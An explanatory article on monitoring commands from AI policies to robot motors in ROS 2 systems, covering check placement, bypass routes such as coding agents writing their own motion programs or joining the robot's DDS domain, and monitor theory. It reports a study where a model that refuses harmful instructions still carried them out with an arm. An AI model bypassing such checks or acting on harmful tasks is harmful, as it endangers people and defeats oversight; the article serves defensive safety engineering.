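# Monitoring the commands between a robot's AI and its motors

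## How a model's decision becomes a robot's movement

Many robots now take their instructions from an AI model. The policy, which is the part of the software that chooses the robot's actions, sends its decisions as data through a series of ordinary programs rather than directly to the motors. These programs turn the decisions into speeds, then into targets for individual wheels or joints, and finally into electric current. Command monitoring places a check somewhere along this series so that a program other than the policy can inspect a command, record it and, if necessary, stop it before anything moves. A check can act only on the commands that pass through it, and only in the time available at that point. The form of the commands and the time available differ greatly from one end of the series to the other.

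### Programs that exchange messages

Much of the research on such checks concerns robots that run ROS 2, version 2 of the Robot Operating System. *Implementing a Robot Intrusion Prevention System (RIPS) for ROS 2* (Soriano-Salvador, Martín-Rico and Guardiola Múzquiz, 2024) calls it the de facto standard for robotic applications. Despite its name, ROS 2 is a collection of libraries and tools that usually runs on Linux. Its core is middleware, software that carries messages between the programs on a robot.

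*Robot Operating System 2* (Macenski, Foote and colleagues, 2022) describes how device drivers, perception and control run as separate components and share data through explicit messages. A node is a program, or part of one, that exchanges these messages. Nodes communicate in three ways. A topic is a named stream of messages. For example, a laser scanner's driver publishes distance readings to a topic, and the navigation software subscribes to it. A service is a request with a reply. A ROS action suits long jobs such as driving across a building, because the requesting node sends a goal, receives progress reports and can cancel. Every message has a declared type, so a velocity command always has the same fields and a checking program can read it reliably.

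Because topics are anonymous, a developer can monitor one by subscribing to it, without changing any other program. But anonymity also makes monitoring harder, because several nodes may publish to the same topic, and by default a node that subscribes to velocity commands acts on them regardless of which node sent them.

ROS 2 normally sends its messages over DDS, the Data Distribution Service, an open standard also used in military, spacecraft and financial systems. DDS lets nodes find one another directly, whereas the first version of ROS depended on a central name server. DDS includes authentication, encryption and access control, but ROS 2 leaves them off by default. An intermediate layer separates ROS 2 from the messaging middleware, so an integrator can swap the middleware without rewriting the robot's code. The default is still a DDS product in Lyrical Luth, the May 2026 release, which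 will be supported until May 2031 according to the ROS 2 Release Team's *ROS 2 Lyrical Luth Released!*. The platform notes in ROS's *Lyrical Luth* list Zenoh, which is not DDS, at the same top level of support. Anyone installing a check that relies on DDS features therefore needs to find out first which middleware the robot runs.

### One metre forward

Suppose someone types "move forward one metre" to a small wheeled robot. *ROSClaw* (Cardenas, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) uses this request to test a system for connecting language models to ROS 2 robots. The policy here is a language-model agent, a language model that controls the robot by calling tools and sees the result of each call before making the next.

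Before the request arrives, a discovery node lists the robot's topics, services and actions. ROSClaw puts that list into the model's prompt together with the speed limits, which on the wheeled test robot were 1.0 metre per second forward and 1.5 radians per second turning. The model has eight tools, including ones for publishing to a topic, sending a ROS action goal and fetching a camera image. It answers the request with a tool call, a short piece of structured text that gives a tool's name and the values to use. Ordinary code reads that text and carries out the operation. A check made before the operation has only the text to examine, and the robot has not moved yet.

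To move the robot one metre forward, the model has two sensible options. It can send a navigation goal, a ROS action that contains a position one metre ahead. Nav2, the usual navigation software for ROS 2, then works out a path and issues the velocities itself. Or the model can publish a velocity directly to the topic that moves the robot, by convention `/cmd_vel`. A velocity message contains a forward speed and a turning rate, but no distance. To cover one metre at 0.2 metres per second, the robot has to hold that speed for five seconds and then stop, so the distance it travels depends on the model's arithmetic and the timing of the messages.

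The next program is the motion controller. For a robot with a driven wheel on each side there is a ready-made one, which ROS's *diff_drive_controller* documents. It belongs to ros2_control, the low-level control framework of ROS 2, and it converts the speed of the robot's body into wheel speeds. If $v$ is the forward speed, $\omega$ the turning rate, $b$ the distance between the wheels and $r$ their radius, the geometry gives

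$$\omega_{\text{left}} = \frac{v - \omega b/2}{r}, \qquad \omega_{\text{right}} = \frac{v + \omega b/2}{r}.$$

To drive straight at 0.2 metres per second, a robot with wheels of 5 cm radius must turn each wheel at 4 radians per second, or a little under two thirds of a revolution per second.

This controller can cap speed, acceleration and jerk, but the cap on forward speed is off by default in ros2_control's published parameter list. The controller also stops the robot if no new velocity command arrives within a set time, by default half a second, during which a robot moving at 0.2 metres per second travels ten centimetres. Cardenas and colleagues measured an average of 1.3 to 2.3 seconds for each turn of the language model, so if the model published one velocity per turn with these defaults, the robot would stop between commands. To keep the robot moving, an ordinary program has to repeat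 the command between turns. A check on the topic would then receive that program's messages, perhaps dozens of them for a single decision of the model.

The controller sends the wheel speeds to the motor drive, the power electronics that feed the motor. The drive repeatedly measures the motor's speed or current, compares it with the target and adjusts the voltage. The targets reach the drive through a hardware link such as CAN, a data bus common in vehicles and machinery, or PWM, a signal that encodes a value in the width of its pulses. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot safety, places the boundary between a robot's system software and its physical layer at these links. In the other direction, sensors count the turns of the wheels, the controller uses the counts to estimate how far the robot has gone, and the agent can read that estimate on another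 topic.

In the ROSClaw tests, four language models completed between 84 and 98 percent of simple direct commands like this one, with distance errors of between 6 and 19 cm. Cardenas and colleagues counted a direct command as complete when the log contained the right kind of message with values close to the target, so only the distance errors measure how the robot actually moved.

### Where the topics end

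A monitor that subscribes to topics cannot observe the last stretch of software before the hardware. ros2_control's *Getting Started* describes an architecture in which controllers compare a desired value with a measured one and compute a correction, and hardware components translate the result for a particular motor or arm. A controller manager connects the two and runs a loop that reads the hardware, updates every active controller and writes the results back. The framework is common in both industry and research. According to *ros2 fanuc interface* (2025), most industrial robots have some degree of integration with it, and hardware interfaces for arms by KUKA, Universal Robots, ABB and Franka are freely available.

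Controllers and hardware components are plugins that the manager loads into one process. lbr-stack's *lbr_ros2_control* notes that they exchange values through shared memory, not over topics. A program that subscribed to every topic on the robot would therefore miss the targets sent to the wheels or joints, unless a controller published a copy. The two-wheel controller can publish its velocity command after applying its limits, but only if the integrator turns this on. The manager also accepts service requests to load, start and stop controllers, so the software between the topic and the motor can change while the robot is running.

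### Models that output motion directly

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction directly into motion commands, with no tool call in between. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, describe the control of an AI-driven robot as a loop. The system estimates the state of the world from the user's task, its memory and its latest observations, then reasons internally, makes a plan and chooses an action. The action changes the state of the robot and, through it, the physical surroundings, which supply the next observation. With a language-model agent, an engineer can often read the plan in plain text and can always read the tool call. An end-to-end VLA may output only the action, leaving the state estimate, reasoning and plan inside the network.

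The model's output is often an action chunk, a short run of motion commands, such as the positions of every joint for the next half second. If a network produces 25 sets of joint targets at a time and the controller sends them to the arm at 50 per second, the network has to run only twice a second. Until the next chunk arrives, the arm follows targets that the network computed from an older image.

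For someone writing a check, the two kinds of command differ mainly in what they show about the task. A navigation goal has a meaning that a person can state, such as "go to this spot." A program can test whether a row of joint positions would move the arm too fast, too far or too close to the robot's own body, but the row doesn't show which cup the arm is reaching for. Liu and colleagues list new observable interfaces for end-to-end VLAs among the field's open problems. The difficulty is smaller in systems where a language model splits a task into steps and hands each one to a separate skill, which may itself be a VLA. These systems still produce a readable request for each step, though the low-level commands may not carry it out.

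### From seconds to fractions of a millisecond

The layers run at very different speeds. In the table below, the figures for language models and message transport come from Cardenas and colleagues. The control loop figures are example configurations from ROS's *Running Controllers Asynchronously* and ros2_control's page on update rates, and real robots vary. The figures for VLAs and motor drives are only common orders of magnitude.

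| Layer | What it produces | Typical time |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | A tool call | 1–3 s per turn |
| VLA | A chunk of motion commands | Tenths of a second per chunk; the commands in it follow one another within hundredths |
| Message transport | A delivered message | Under 1 ms by DDS on a local network; 5–10 ms through a web bridge; 20–100 ms over a remote peer-to-peer link |
| ros2_control loop | Wheel or joint targets | 1–10 ms per cycle; a single slow controller may take 50 ms |
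| Motor drive | Current in the motor | Well under 1 ms per cycle |

A robot moving at half a metre per second travels one metre during a language model's two-second turn, but only half a millimetre between cycles of a 1000 Hz control loop. Cardenas and colleagues leave obstacle avoidance, force control and balance to dedicated controllers because these tasks need loops shorter than 100 ms.

The same figures determine how long a check can take. A check on tool calls, where commands are easiest to interpret but furthest from the movement, can take a few hundred milliseconds without much harm because the model itself takes longer. That is enough time for an elaborate judgement about what the request means. A check inside a 500 Hz loop has to finish well within two milliseconds, so it is suited to comparing numbers.

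### The reference monitor

Computer security has had a standard for this kind of checkpoint for half a century. In 1972 a panel working for the US Air Force studied computers that people with different security clearances had to share. Its report, Anderson (1972), *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, built its recommendations on the idea of a reference monitor. Whenever a program refers to data, to a device or to another program, a mechanism compares that reference with a list of what the program's user may do. Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism:

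- It must always be invoked. If some programs are exempt, they become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the other requirements themselves.
- It must be tamper-proof, since nobody can rely on a check that someone else can alter.
- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing. Otherwise there is no way to know that it works in every case.

Security engineers call the property behind constant invocation complete mediation: every request passes the check, with no route around it.

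The report applied these requirements to a Honeywell machine of the time. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But programs had to call the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with that confinement suspended, so the check was not always invoked. If the operating system itself is counted as the check, then the check and its supporting software consisted of 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify.

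A command check on a robot can be judged by the same three requirements. For example, a speed check in the tool layer of a language-model agent is always invoked only if tool calls are the agent's only way to reach the wheels. It is tamper-proof only if the agent cannot change the limit, even if it can write and run code on the same computer. It is small enough to verify if it just compares two numbers, but not if it is another large neural network, however well that network does in tests. Cardenas and colleagues claim only that their speed limit covers direct commands that pass through ROSClaw, and they state that it is not a formal safety certificate.

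The comparison is limited because Anderson's mechanism decides whether a command is permitted, and on a robot a permitted command can still be dangerous. Moving at half a metre per second is harmless in an empty corridor but harmful when someone is standing right in front of the robot. Refusing a command is also simpler on a computer, where the file just stays closed, whereas a walking robot or a drone that receives no further commands may fall. Anderson also assumed, among other things, reliable identification of users, protected communications and working hardware, none of which is guaranteed on a robot. Anderson saw little chance of making a system secure by retrofit, which is discouraging for anyone who has to add a check to an existing robot.

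### Accidents, intruders and the AI itself

People install command checks to prevent accidents, to keep out intruders and to constrain the AI, three purposes that are easy to confuse. Feng and colleagues write that safety traditionally deals with random faults and unintended interactions, while security deals with deliberate hostile action. They add that the two kinds of problem often have the same consequences, since a collision is the same whether a laser scanner missed the obstacle because of an attacker's light or an unlucky reflection.

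Some hazards need stronger checks than others. A simple cap in the right place is enough for an accident, such as a programming error that turns 0.5 metres per second into 5, because nothing is trying to get past the limit. For the most serious hazards, engineers use safety-rated functions, which are stops and limits certified to a functional-safety standard.

Intruders look for unguarded routes. Soriano-Salvador and colleagues' intrusion prevention system defends against them by monitoring which nodes are active and what messages they publish. When a rule matches, it can bar the robot from a place or switch off its arm. Protection against faults is weak evidence of protection against deliberate attacks. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, Anderson (1972) judged that the computers of the time had limited protection against accidental violations and virtually none against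 deliberate ones.

Constraining the AI is a different problem because the policy already has valid credentials and a legitimate reason to send commands. Authentication can prove where a command came from, but not whether the robot should carry it out. Anderson's panel similarly distinguished an outsider who must first break in from a malicious user who already has access, and considered the user the harder problem. A robot's model can issue a harmful command without anyone intending harm, either because it misread an instruction or because of a flaw in what it learned. Liu and colleagues also point out that an attacker may not need to touch a motor controller or a ROS node if false information can lead the model to issue the harmful command itself.

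A speed limit that a node stores as an adjustable setting protects against programming errors, but not against an intruder who can change the setting or a language-model agent that has been given a tool for changing settings. ROSClaw includes such a tool, which Cardenas and colleagues disabled for their experiments on the wheeled robot.

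## Finding every route to the motors and choosing where to check

Complete mediation requires a check on every command path, meaning every route by which the policy's decisions can reach a motor. An installer therefore needs to list these paths before choosing where to check. The velocity topic is the obvious first entry, and there are usually others.

### What belongs in the inventory

A robot may accept velocities on more than one topic, and an arm usually doesn't use the velocity topic at all. The common ROS 2 controller for arms takes trajectories, which are lists of joint positions with times. ros2_control's documentation gives two ways to send them, a topic and a ROS action. A message on the topic can override the action's current goal without aborting the action. A monitor that followed only the action would show the goal as still running while the arm did something else.

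Each ROS action consists of several routes. *ROSMonitoring in Action* (Paltrinieri and Ferrando, 2026) explains that ROS 2 builds every action from three services, which submit a goal, cancel it and fetch its result, and two topics, which report progress and status. Once the program that executes the goal has accepted it, blocking the progress reports leaves the robot moving, and only a cancellation stops the robot.

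Services can change how the robot moves without containing any motion command. For example, the controller manager has services that start and stop controllers, and legged robots add services for gaits and arm movements. Cardenas and colleagues found that all four language models they tested proposed forbidden operations somewhat more often on a quadruped and a humanoid than on a wheeled robot. They attribute this to the larger number of gait modes and arm services.

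Parameters are named settings that a node stores and that other programs can change while it runs. iRobot Education's *Create® 3 Safety Overrides* describes a parameter on a small educational robot that can turn off the safety features, which raises the top speed from 0.306 to 0.460 metres per second. At the higher speed the robot may not stop in time at a drop. iRobot Education's *ROS 2 APIs* lists more parameters, including an acceleration limit and switches for individual reflexes, such as those for bumps and cliffs. After such a change, a check on the velocity topic would still pass the same slow commands, even though the robot might now drive off a step.

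Other routes have no ROS 2 message to inspect. Many manufacturers supply their own library or network protocol for their robots. A program can also call a driver inside its own process, as in ros2_control. A process with permission to open the serial port or CAN link to the drives can command them without any of the robot's other software. AutonomyOps, which makes software for controlling what ROS 2 programs may do, handles this last route separately from messages. Its *Container Hardening + Syscall Mediation* describes a layer that restricts what a process can request from the operating system.

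Listing the topics, services and actions on a running robot is quick, but it misses manufacturers' interfaces, in-process calls and any program that isn't running at the time. Working backwards from the drives is more reliable. For each motor link, the installer identifies which processes can write to it, what inputs those processes accept and which programs can reach those inputs. The installer then starts from the policy and checks everything that its user account can run, open or connect to.

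In a reply to Tushar's Open Robotics forum thread, *Exploring Runtime Trust and Authorization Patterns for ROS2-Based Autonomous Systems*, the developer of a tool for remote robot operations recommends going further by requiring each program to declare in advance every topic, service, file and command it uses. The system would refuse everything else, and people could review the declarations as an inventory.

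Coding agents make the inventory much longer, because it has to include whatever a newly written program could reach. *OpenRUA* (Chu, Barr and colleagues, 2026) gave off-the-shelf coding agents a terminal on the robot's computer, its ordinary ROS 2 interfaces and a folder of documentation and starter programs, with no tool layer designed for agents. In simulation, Claude Code running Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 99.0 percent of trials on one manipulation benchmark and 87.0 percent on another. In about 96 percent of episodes, the agent wrote its own programs for sending motion commands.

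### VLAs with and without ROS 2

Published VLA systems differ in how their commands reach the arm. *A Sim-to-Real Integration Pipeline* (Kappel, Grislain and colleagues, 2026) describes a learned policy that controls a Franka FR3 arm through two custom ROS actions. The first sends a camera image to the model and returns a chunk of eight small gripper movements. The second sends that chunk to a server, which plans a path and moves the joints. A check on a velocity topic would receive nothing from this system, but a check on the second action would receive one goal per chunk, before any of the eight movements begins.

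In *How to Better Train VLAs* (2026), software switched the Kuavo humanoid's arm into an external-control mode, then sent joint targets through ROS and the manufacturer's development kit. The robot's own controller computed the final joint commands, accounting for balance and joint limits. The mode switch also belongs in the inventory, since it comes before any outside control of the arm.

*Differentiate-and-Inject* (2026) describes a UR3 industrial arm controlled without ROS 2. The VLA produces 25 actions per second, an interpolation step divides each into five, and the arm receives the resulting 125 commands per second over RTDE, the manufacturer's real-time interface. A monitor that subscribed to ROS 2 topics would miss all of these commands. The check would have to go in the interpolating program, between that program and the arm, or in the arm's controller.

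### Five places for a check

The table compares five places to check commands, from a listener beside the command path to hardware at the drives. The relay's delay comes from Paltrinieri and Ferrando's tests, in which the checking program approved every message, so checking against real rules would add to it.

| Position | What it can see | What it can stop | Added delay | If it crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
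| Passive listener | Messages on the topics it subscribes to | Nothing directly, though it can raise an alarm or request a stop | None on the command path | The robot carries on unmonitored |
| Relay that every message must cross | All messages on the routes it covers, including goals for different parts of the robot | Any message before delivery; a goal already under way needs a cancellation | About 5–17 ms per short ROS action | New commands stop arriving, but an accepted goal may continue |
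| Hook in the agent's tool interface | The tool call and, if the integrator supplies it, the user's request | The call, before the robot receives anything | Negligible for comparing numbers; up to seconds for another model's judgement | Depends on the code: either all calls fail or they go through unchecked |
| Limit inside the motion controller | Target and measured speeds or positions | Excessive motion from any program that uses this controller | No extra message, but the calculation must fit into the control cycle | The controller may fail too, so the drive needs its own timeout |
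| Separate hardware near the drives | Actual motion and signals from safety sensors | All motion of the drives it controls | None on normal commands | A safety-rated device should bring the robot to a stop |

A passive listener is the easiest to add because it can't interrupt a working robot. *Stop “Ghost Commands” on Bad Wi-Fi*, a post on the Open Robotics forum, introduced a guard that overrode velocity commands. Other users objected, one because the safe way to stop differs between vehicles, and the developer rebuilt the guard as an observer that only reports when a robot fails to carry out its commands. Another contributor to Tushar's thread recommends recording normal behaviour before blocking anything. That contributor's check had fired in 5 of 100 harmless episodes, all in two of the ten tasks, which suggested the limit was in the wrong place.

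The effect of a relay crash depends on the type of command the relay carries. If a relay for velocity commands crashes, a controller with a timeout stops the wheels. If a relay for navigation goals crashes, the navigation software still has the goal it received earlier and continues to issue velocity commands. The installer has to decide in advance what should cancel that goal.

A hook in the tool interface works best with a small set of tools that have clear arguments. With an agent like the one in OpenRUA, the hook would receive a terminal command or an entire program and would have to infer what motion it might cause. Where the hook runs also matters. *APEXA* (2026), a system in which language models operate equipment at a synchrotron X-ray facility, has five checks on motor commands, including checks on travel limits, speed and duration. They run in the server that sends commands to the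 hardware, outside the model and its prompt, and every motor command the model issues passes through them.

A limit in the motion controller applies to every program that uses that controller, including ones the installer never thought of. It doesn't apply to a second controller for the same joints, and anything that can change the limit's settings can weaken it, as with the Create 3's override parameter.

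### Intent near the model, physics near the motors

Some dangers can be detected only by a check near the model. In *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting*, Grover (2026) had GPT-6 Astra control a low-cost arm in three household tasks with well-known hazards, such as putting a knife in a toy basket. The model attempted the harmful task in all 15 trials and completed it in four. Grover then tested a check that, before the first motion, gives the same model the same camera images and asks whether it would carry out the instruction. The check would have stopped all 15 harmful trials and none of 15 harmless ones.

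A speed or position limit could not have made that distinction, because an arm moves in much the same way to put a spoon in the basket. But 30 trials with obvious hazards are weak evidence of how the check would handle subtler ones, and this kind of check does not meet Anderson's requirement that it be small enough to verify.

Other dangers are visible only near the motors. A tool call for 0.3 metres per second looks the same whether the floor continues or ends at a staircase, and whether the wheels grip or slip. The motion controller has fresh wheel measurements, and a safety sensor can detect a person or a drop, but neither has information about why the robot is moving.

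A relay in the middle has some of both. It can compare goals meant for different parts of the robot, so the one in Paltrinieri and Ferrando's simulation could block a goal that would open the gripper while the base was driving.

An arm may accept commands through a topic, a ROS action and a manufacturer's library, but all three routes end at the same drives. Every command is therefore easiest to check near the motors, although its purpose is no longer visible there. The purpose is clearest near the model, where a check is also easiest to bypass. Limits on speed, force and joint travel belong as close to the drives as possible, but the task has to be judged before it becomes a stream of numbers. A robot that faces danger from both unsafe movements and harmful tasks needs a check in each place.

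### A bridge between two communication domains

A relay achieves complete mediation only if messages have no other way across. One published design uses DDS domains, which are numbered groups whose nodes discover only each other. AutonomyOps' *ROS 2 Governed Bridge* documents a bridge program that belongs to two domains. The AI's programs publish in the first, and the motor controllers listen in the second. For each message, the bridge sends a request to a local server, which checks it against a set of rules. If the rules allow the message, the bridge republishes it in the second domain.

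The integrator has to switch on the bridge and list the topics it should carry. Topics not on the list never reach the robot, so forgetting one makes the robot unresponsive rather than letting an unchecked command through. The bridge carries only topic messages, and a navigation goal begins with a service request, so it would need another route with its own check.

AutonomyOps' *ROS 2 Governed Bridge Quickstart* includes a demonstration in which a script publishes three messages to the velocity topic and two to a topic named `/disable_safety`. The bridge passes the three velocity-topic messages, drops the other two and logs all five. The test messages are pieces of text such as "go-left", not velocities, and the rules check only the topic and the kind of request. The bridge would pass a command for 5 metres per second just as it would one for 0.5, so the robot still needs a speed limit somewhere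 else.

If the bridge crashes, messages stop crossing, which is the safer outcome for a robot that can stand still. The AI's programs don't start until the bridge signals that it is ready. But the protection depends on how someone launches the software. According to AutonomyOps' *autonomy ros2*, if the container software Docker is missing, the tool prints a warning and runs ROS 2 without active interception, a mode the company describes as suitable only for development.

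Domain numbers alone do not isolate the robot. AutonomyOps' *ROS 2 SROS 2 / DDS-Security for the Governed Bridge* acknowledges that a program able to run its own code on the AI's side could join the robot's domain directly. A coding agent writes and runs its own code as part of normal operation. To address this, the company requires every participant in the robot's domain to have a certificate and signed permissions. In its test, a message from a publisher with credentials arrives, and a message from one without them does not. These credentials control only DDS traffic, so the AI's process could still reach the motors through any serial port or manufacturer's library it can open.

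### PhyAgentOS and checks in layers

*PhyAgentOS* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) places checks at several positions between AI models and robots. The system is designed so that the planning model cannot send hardware commands. Instead, the model writes a session, a file entry that specifies the goal, the robot, the method of execution, the limits and the conditions for success. A supervisor program picks up the session and runs an admission check before it opens access to the robot. The check tests whether the necessary sensors are available, whether the model and the robot use the same action format, coordinates and control frequency, and whether the session's rules permit the requested operations.

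After admission, a VLA can produce actions in a continuous loop, or a language-model agent can call tools from a list restricted to that session. A converter first translates each action into the robot's own units, coordinate frame and joint order. A component called SafetyGuard then checks the result for invalid numbers and violations of joint, workspace, speed and acceleration limits. It can reject the command, halt the robot or, if the configuration allows it, reduce the value. Conversion needs to come before the check because a target of 30 is a modest rotation in degrees but nearly five full turns in radians.

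Neither check can detect that a program has frozen, so the supervisor also monitors heartbeats, which are regular signals from the session's runner, the policy's server and the robot's software. If the heartbeats stop, the supervisor cancels the session. It also limits how long an unfinished action chunk remains valid. The last layer is the robot's own joint limits, collision detection, controller timeouts and emergency stop, which remain active when everything above them has failed.

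The published evidence for this stack is limited. Liu, Chen and colleagues describe three safety tests on real hardware: submitting incompatible configurations, submitting actions that break the limits, and timing the emergency stop. However, they report no trial counts, rejection rates or stopping times. In their table of 19 robot platforms, they mark six as tested and list the Franka FR3 as simulation only, although they call that arm the main platform for real manipulation in the text.

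The split into two processes also doesn't guarantee complete mediation. If the planning model can run code on a computer with the robot's library installed, the installer still has to block that route to the motors.

Timing limits what the upper layers can do. The supervisor finds new sessions by rereading a file at intervals, so its delay grows with the interval. Liu, Chen and colleagues write that safety violations on a real robot need a response within milliseconds. Rereading a file is fast enough for deciding whether a task may begin, but an urgent stop has to come from SafetyGuard or from the robot itself.

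## Writing rules that can be checked while the robot runs

A check needs a rule precise enough for a program to apply, and some sensible instructions cannot be turned into one. For example, a rule might require the robot to move no faster than 0.3 metres per second whenever a person is nearer than 1 m. If the robot breaks this rule, it does so at a definite moment. But a monitor never has grounds to intervene over "Return to the charger eventually", because however long the robot stays away, it might still go back later.

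### What a monitor can enforce

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) works out which rules a monitor can enforce if it can only halt the program it watches. ("Policies" here means written rules, not AI models.) Such a monitor has access only to the steps of the current run so far, so it can't look ahead or compare the run with others that might have happened. Schneider showed that any rule it enforces must therefore be a safety property, a rule that forbids some definite bad event. Every violation shows after a finite number of steps, and nothing the program does afterwards can undo it. In this technical sense, "never switch on the headlights" is a safety property, but "eventually put out the fire" is not.

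A rule that limits the AI's programs to a list of topics is a safety property, but a ban on leaking information generally isn't, because whether a message gives away a secret depends on what the program would have sent if the secret had been different. When several halting monitors run together, the program has to obey all their rules, so an integrator can write many short rules and check each one where its data is available.

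A monitor still can't enforce some safety properties. Schneider's example is a rule that no user may wait more than a set number of seconds for a resource. A violation happens at a definite moment, but the monitor can't prevent it by halting the program, because time keeps passing. Similarly, a supervisor on a robot can detect that a heartbeat is late but can't make it arrive.

*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) defines exactly which rules a monitor can enforce by separating the events it can prevent from those it can only observe. For example, a monitor can enforce a rule that forbids logins for three time units after a failure, because it can block the logins, even though it controls neither the failure nor the clock. It can't enforce a rule that the system must meet every request within three time units, because the rule is broken when the clock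 passes the deadline, and the monitor can't stop the clock.

The speed limit near people has the same weakness, because a monitor can't control where people walk. If someone steps within 1 metre of a robot moving at 0.8 metres per second, that step breaks the rule before any command could prevent it. The robot therefore has to slow down earlier, though someone who runs can still break the rule. Suppose people walk straight towards the robot at up to 1.6 metres per second and it brakes at 1 metre per second squared. Slowing from 0.8 to 0.3 metres per second takes half a second, during which the person covers 0.8 metres and the robot about 0.28 metres. The robot must start braking when the person is almost 2.1 metres away, and sooner if the detector or the network adds delay.

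Many monitors can do more than halt a program. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) studies monitors that can also suppress a program's actions and insert others. It requires that everything such a monitor lets through obeys the rule, and that a run which already obeyed the rule keeps its meaning. A false stop on a robot fails the second requirement. The paper proves that these monitors can enforce some rules that are not safety properties. The monitor holds back a series of actions while reporting to the program that they have happened, then releases them together once the series is complete and acceptable. This suits transactions, which obey the rule only once they are finished.

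Much of this extra power disappears when the actions are movements. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor can't fake an action that needs an outside system, such as sending an email and waiting for the reply, or safely delay one whose effect depends on when it happens. It can't fake a velocity command because the policy needs the next camera image to show where the robot has moved, and it can't safely delay one because a command released two seconds late may drive the robot into something that wasn't there before. Holding back commands works better when they arrive as a complete batch, such as an action chunk or an arm trajectory, because the monitor can check the whole batch before releasing the first movement. Insertion is also useful, since a monitor can add a stop command or cancel a goal.

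### Rules about events and rules about quantities

An enforceable rule still needs a form that a program can evaluate. Linear temporal logic, or LTL, adds terms for time, such as "always", "eventually" and "until", to ordinary true-or-false logic. A survey by Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, illustrates it with a robot in an office building that must never be in the conference room while the room is busy. With $\mathbf{G}$ for "always", the rule is

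$$\mathbf{G}\,(\text{busy} \Rightarrow \neg\,\text{in conference room}).$$

The same robot must go to the break room at least once and keep returning to two offices forever. In a framework that Mascle, Neider and colleagues credit to Bauer and colleagues, an LTL monitor gives one of three verdicts on the run so far: satisfied, violated or undetermined. While the robot keeps running, the conference-room rule can become violated but never satisfied, and the break-room rule can become satisfied but never violated. The verdict on the two-office rule always stays undetermined, so monitoring it is pointless.

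LTL has no numbers. Signal temporal logic, or STL, works with measured quantities and thresholds, and it can restrict "always" or "eventually" to a time interval. If $d$ is the distance to the nearest person in metres and $v$ the robot's speed in metres per second, the speed limit becomes

$$\mathbf{G}\,(d < 1 \Rightarrow v \le 0.3).$$

### Scoring the speed limit

STL can also measure by how much a robot obeys or breaks a rule. The first step is to rewrite "if A then B" as "not A, or B", as *STeP* (2026) does for robot instructions. The speed limit then requires that the person is at least 1 m away or that the speed is at most 0.3. Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković (2025), in *RTAMT*, present a software library that builds STL monitors, including ones for ROS. In its standard scoring, a comparison scores its distance from the threshold, "or" takes the larger of two scores, and "always" takes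 the smallest score over time:

$$\text{score} = \min_t \, \max(d_t - 1,\; 0.3 - v_t).$$

Three samples from a run might look like this:

| Distance (m) | Speed (m/s) | $d - 1$ | $0.3 - v$ | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | −0.5 | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | −0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | −0.3 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

The minimum is −0.1. It is negative because the robot broke the rule in the third sample, moving 0.1 metres per second too fast. The 0.05 in the second sample shows that the robot was close to the limit, a warning that a true-or-false check would not give.

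The score of 0.4 is a distance and the score of 0.05 is a speed, so comparing them means little unless the rule's author first scales both quantities. A score can also make a bad violation look slight. If someone is 0.95 m from a robot moving at 0.8 metres per second, the score is only −0.05, because the smallest change that would satisfy the rule is for the person to step back 5 cm. The library has a variant of the score that separates inputs from outputs. If the author declares the distance an input, which the robot has to take as given, the same sample scores −0.5. The first sample in the table then scores plus infinity, which indicates that the robot met the rule only because nobody was near.

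A rule that uses "always" also covers the future, for which a running monitor has no data, so Yamaguchi and colleagues recommend logical operators that refer to the past, such as "at every moment so far". If a rule allows five time units for a response, their library waits five time units before reporting whether the rule was met. With "at every moment so far", a single violation keeps the score at −0.1 for the rest of the run. Someone who wants to know whether the robot is back within its limits therefore needs a rule that covers a recent period, such as the last two seconds. A monitor that works on samples misses anything that happens between them.

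### From a requirement to a ROS 2 node

Engineers usually write requirements in ordinary language, which is often ambiguous. *Monitoring ROS2* (Perez, Mavridou and colleagues, 2022) describes a chain of three tools, developed largely at NASA, that turns requirements written in restricted English into a working monitor. One example is a passenger drone whose motors draw too much current in strong wind. The requirement is that if the current and the wind speed both stay above their thresholds for ten seconds, the current must fall back to its threshold within the next ten seconds.

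The author enters this rule in FRET, the Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool, by filling in fields for when the requirement applies, what triggers it, which component it concerns, what that component must do and how soon. According to *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (2025), only the component, the word "shall" and the response are mandatory. FRET turns the sentence into a temporal-logic formula about the past. The second tool, Ogma, translates the formula into Copilot, a language for monitors. Copilot's compiler then produces C code that always finishes in a predictable time. *From Requirements to Autonomous Flight* (2020) describes an early version of Ogma built for aircraft software, and Perez and colleagues extended it to ROS 2.

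For ROS 2, Ogma also needs a list of the topic and data type for each quantity in the requirement. It then generates a node that subscribes to those topics and publishes an empty message whenever the robot violates the requirement. A second node logs the violation. The generated node only monitors, so it can't hold back a command as ROSMonitoring can. Other researchers have used ROSMonitoring to test navigation and arm rules.

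A rule written in restricted English can still mean something its writer didn't intend. In FRET, a condition triggers the response at the moment it becomes true. If someone enters "person nearer than 1 m" as the condition and asks for the speed limit "immediately", the monitor would check the speed only when the person arrives, not for as long as the person stays. FRET includes a simulator and diagrams that can reveal such mistakes. Time limits can also go wrong. FRET counts the ten seconds in the drone example as ten time steps, but the 2022 version of the generated node reran its monitors whenever a message arrived on any input topic. If each rerun counts as a step and messages arrive 50 times a second, ten steps take a fifth of a second. Perez and colleagues list running the monitors on a fixed clock as future work.

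### Compiling laboratory rules

*LabGuard* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) starts from text written for people, such as laboratory safety manuals and chemical hazard statements. It uses a fine-tuned language model to translate each rule into six fields: the type of constraint, the substances, the actions it applies to, the condition to test, the severity and the response. For example, a warning not to mix hydrochloric acid with sodium hypochlorite becomes a rule that blocks pouring, transferring or mixing if the destination already contains an incompatible substance.

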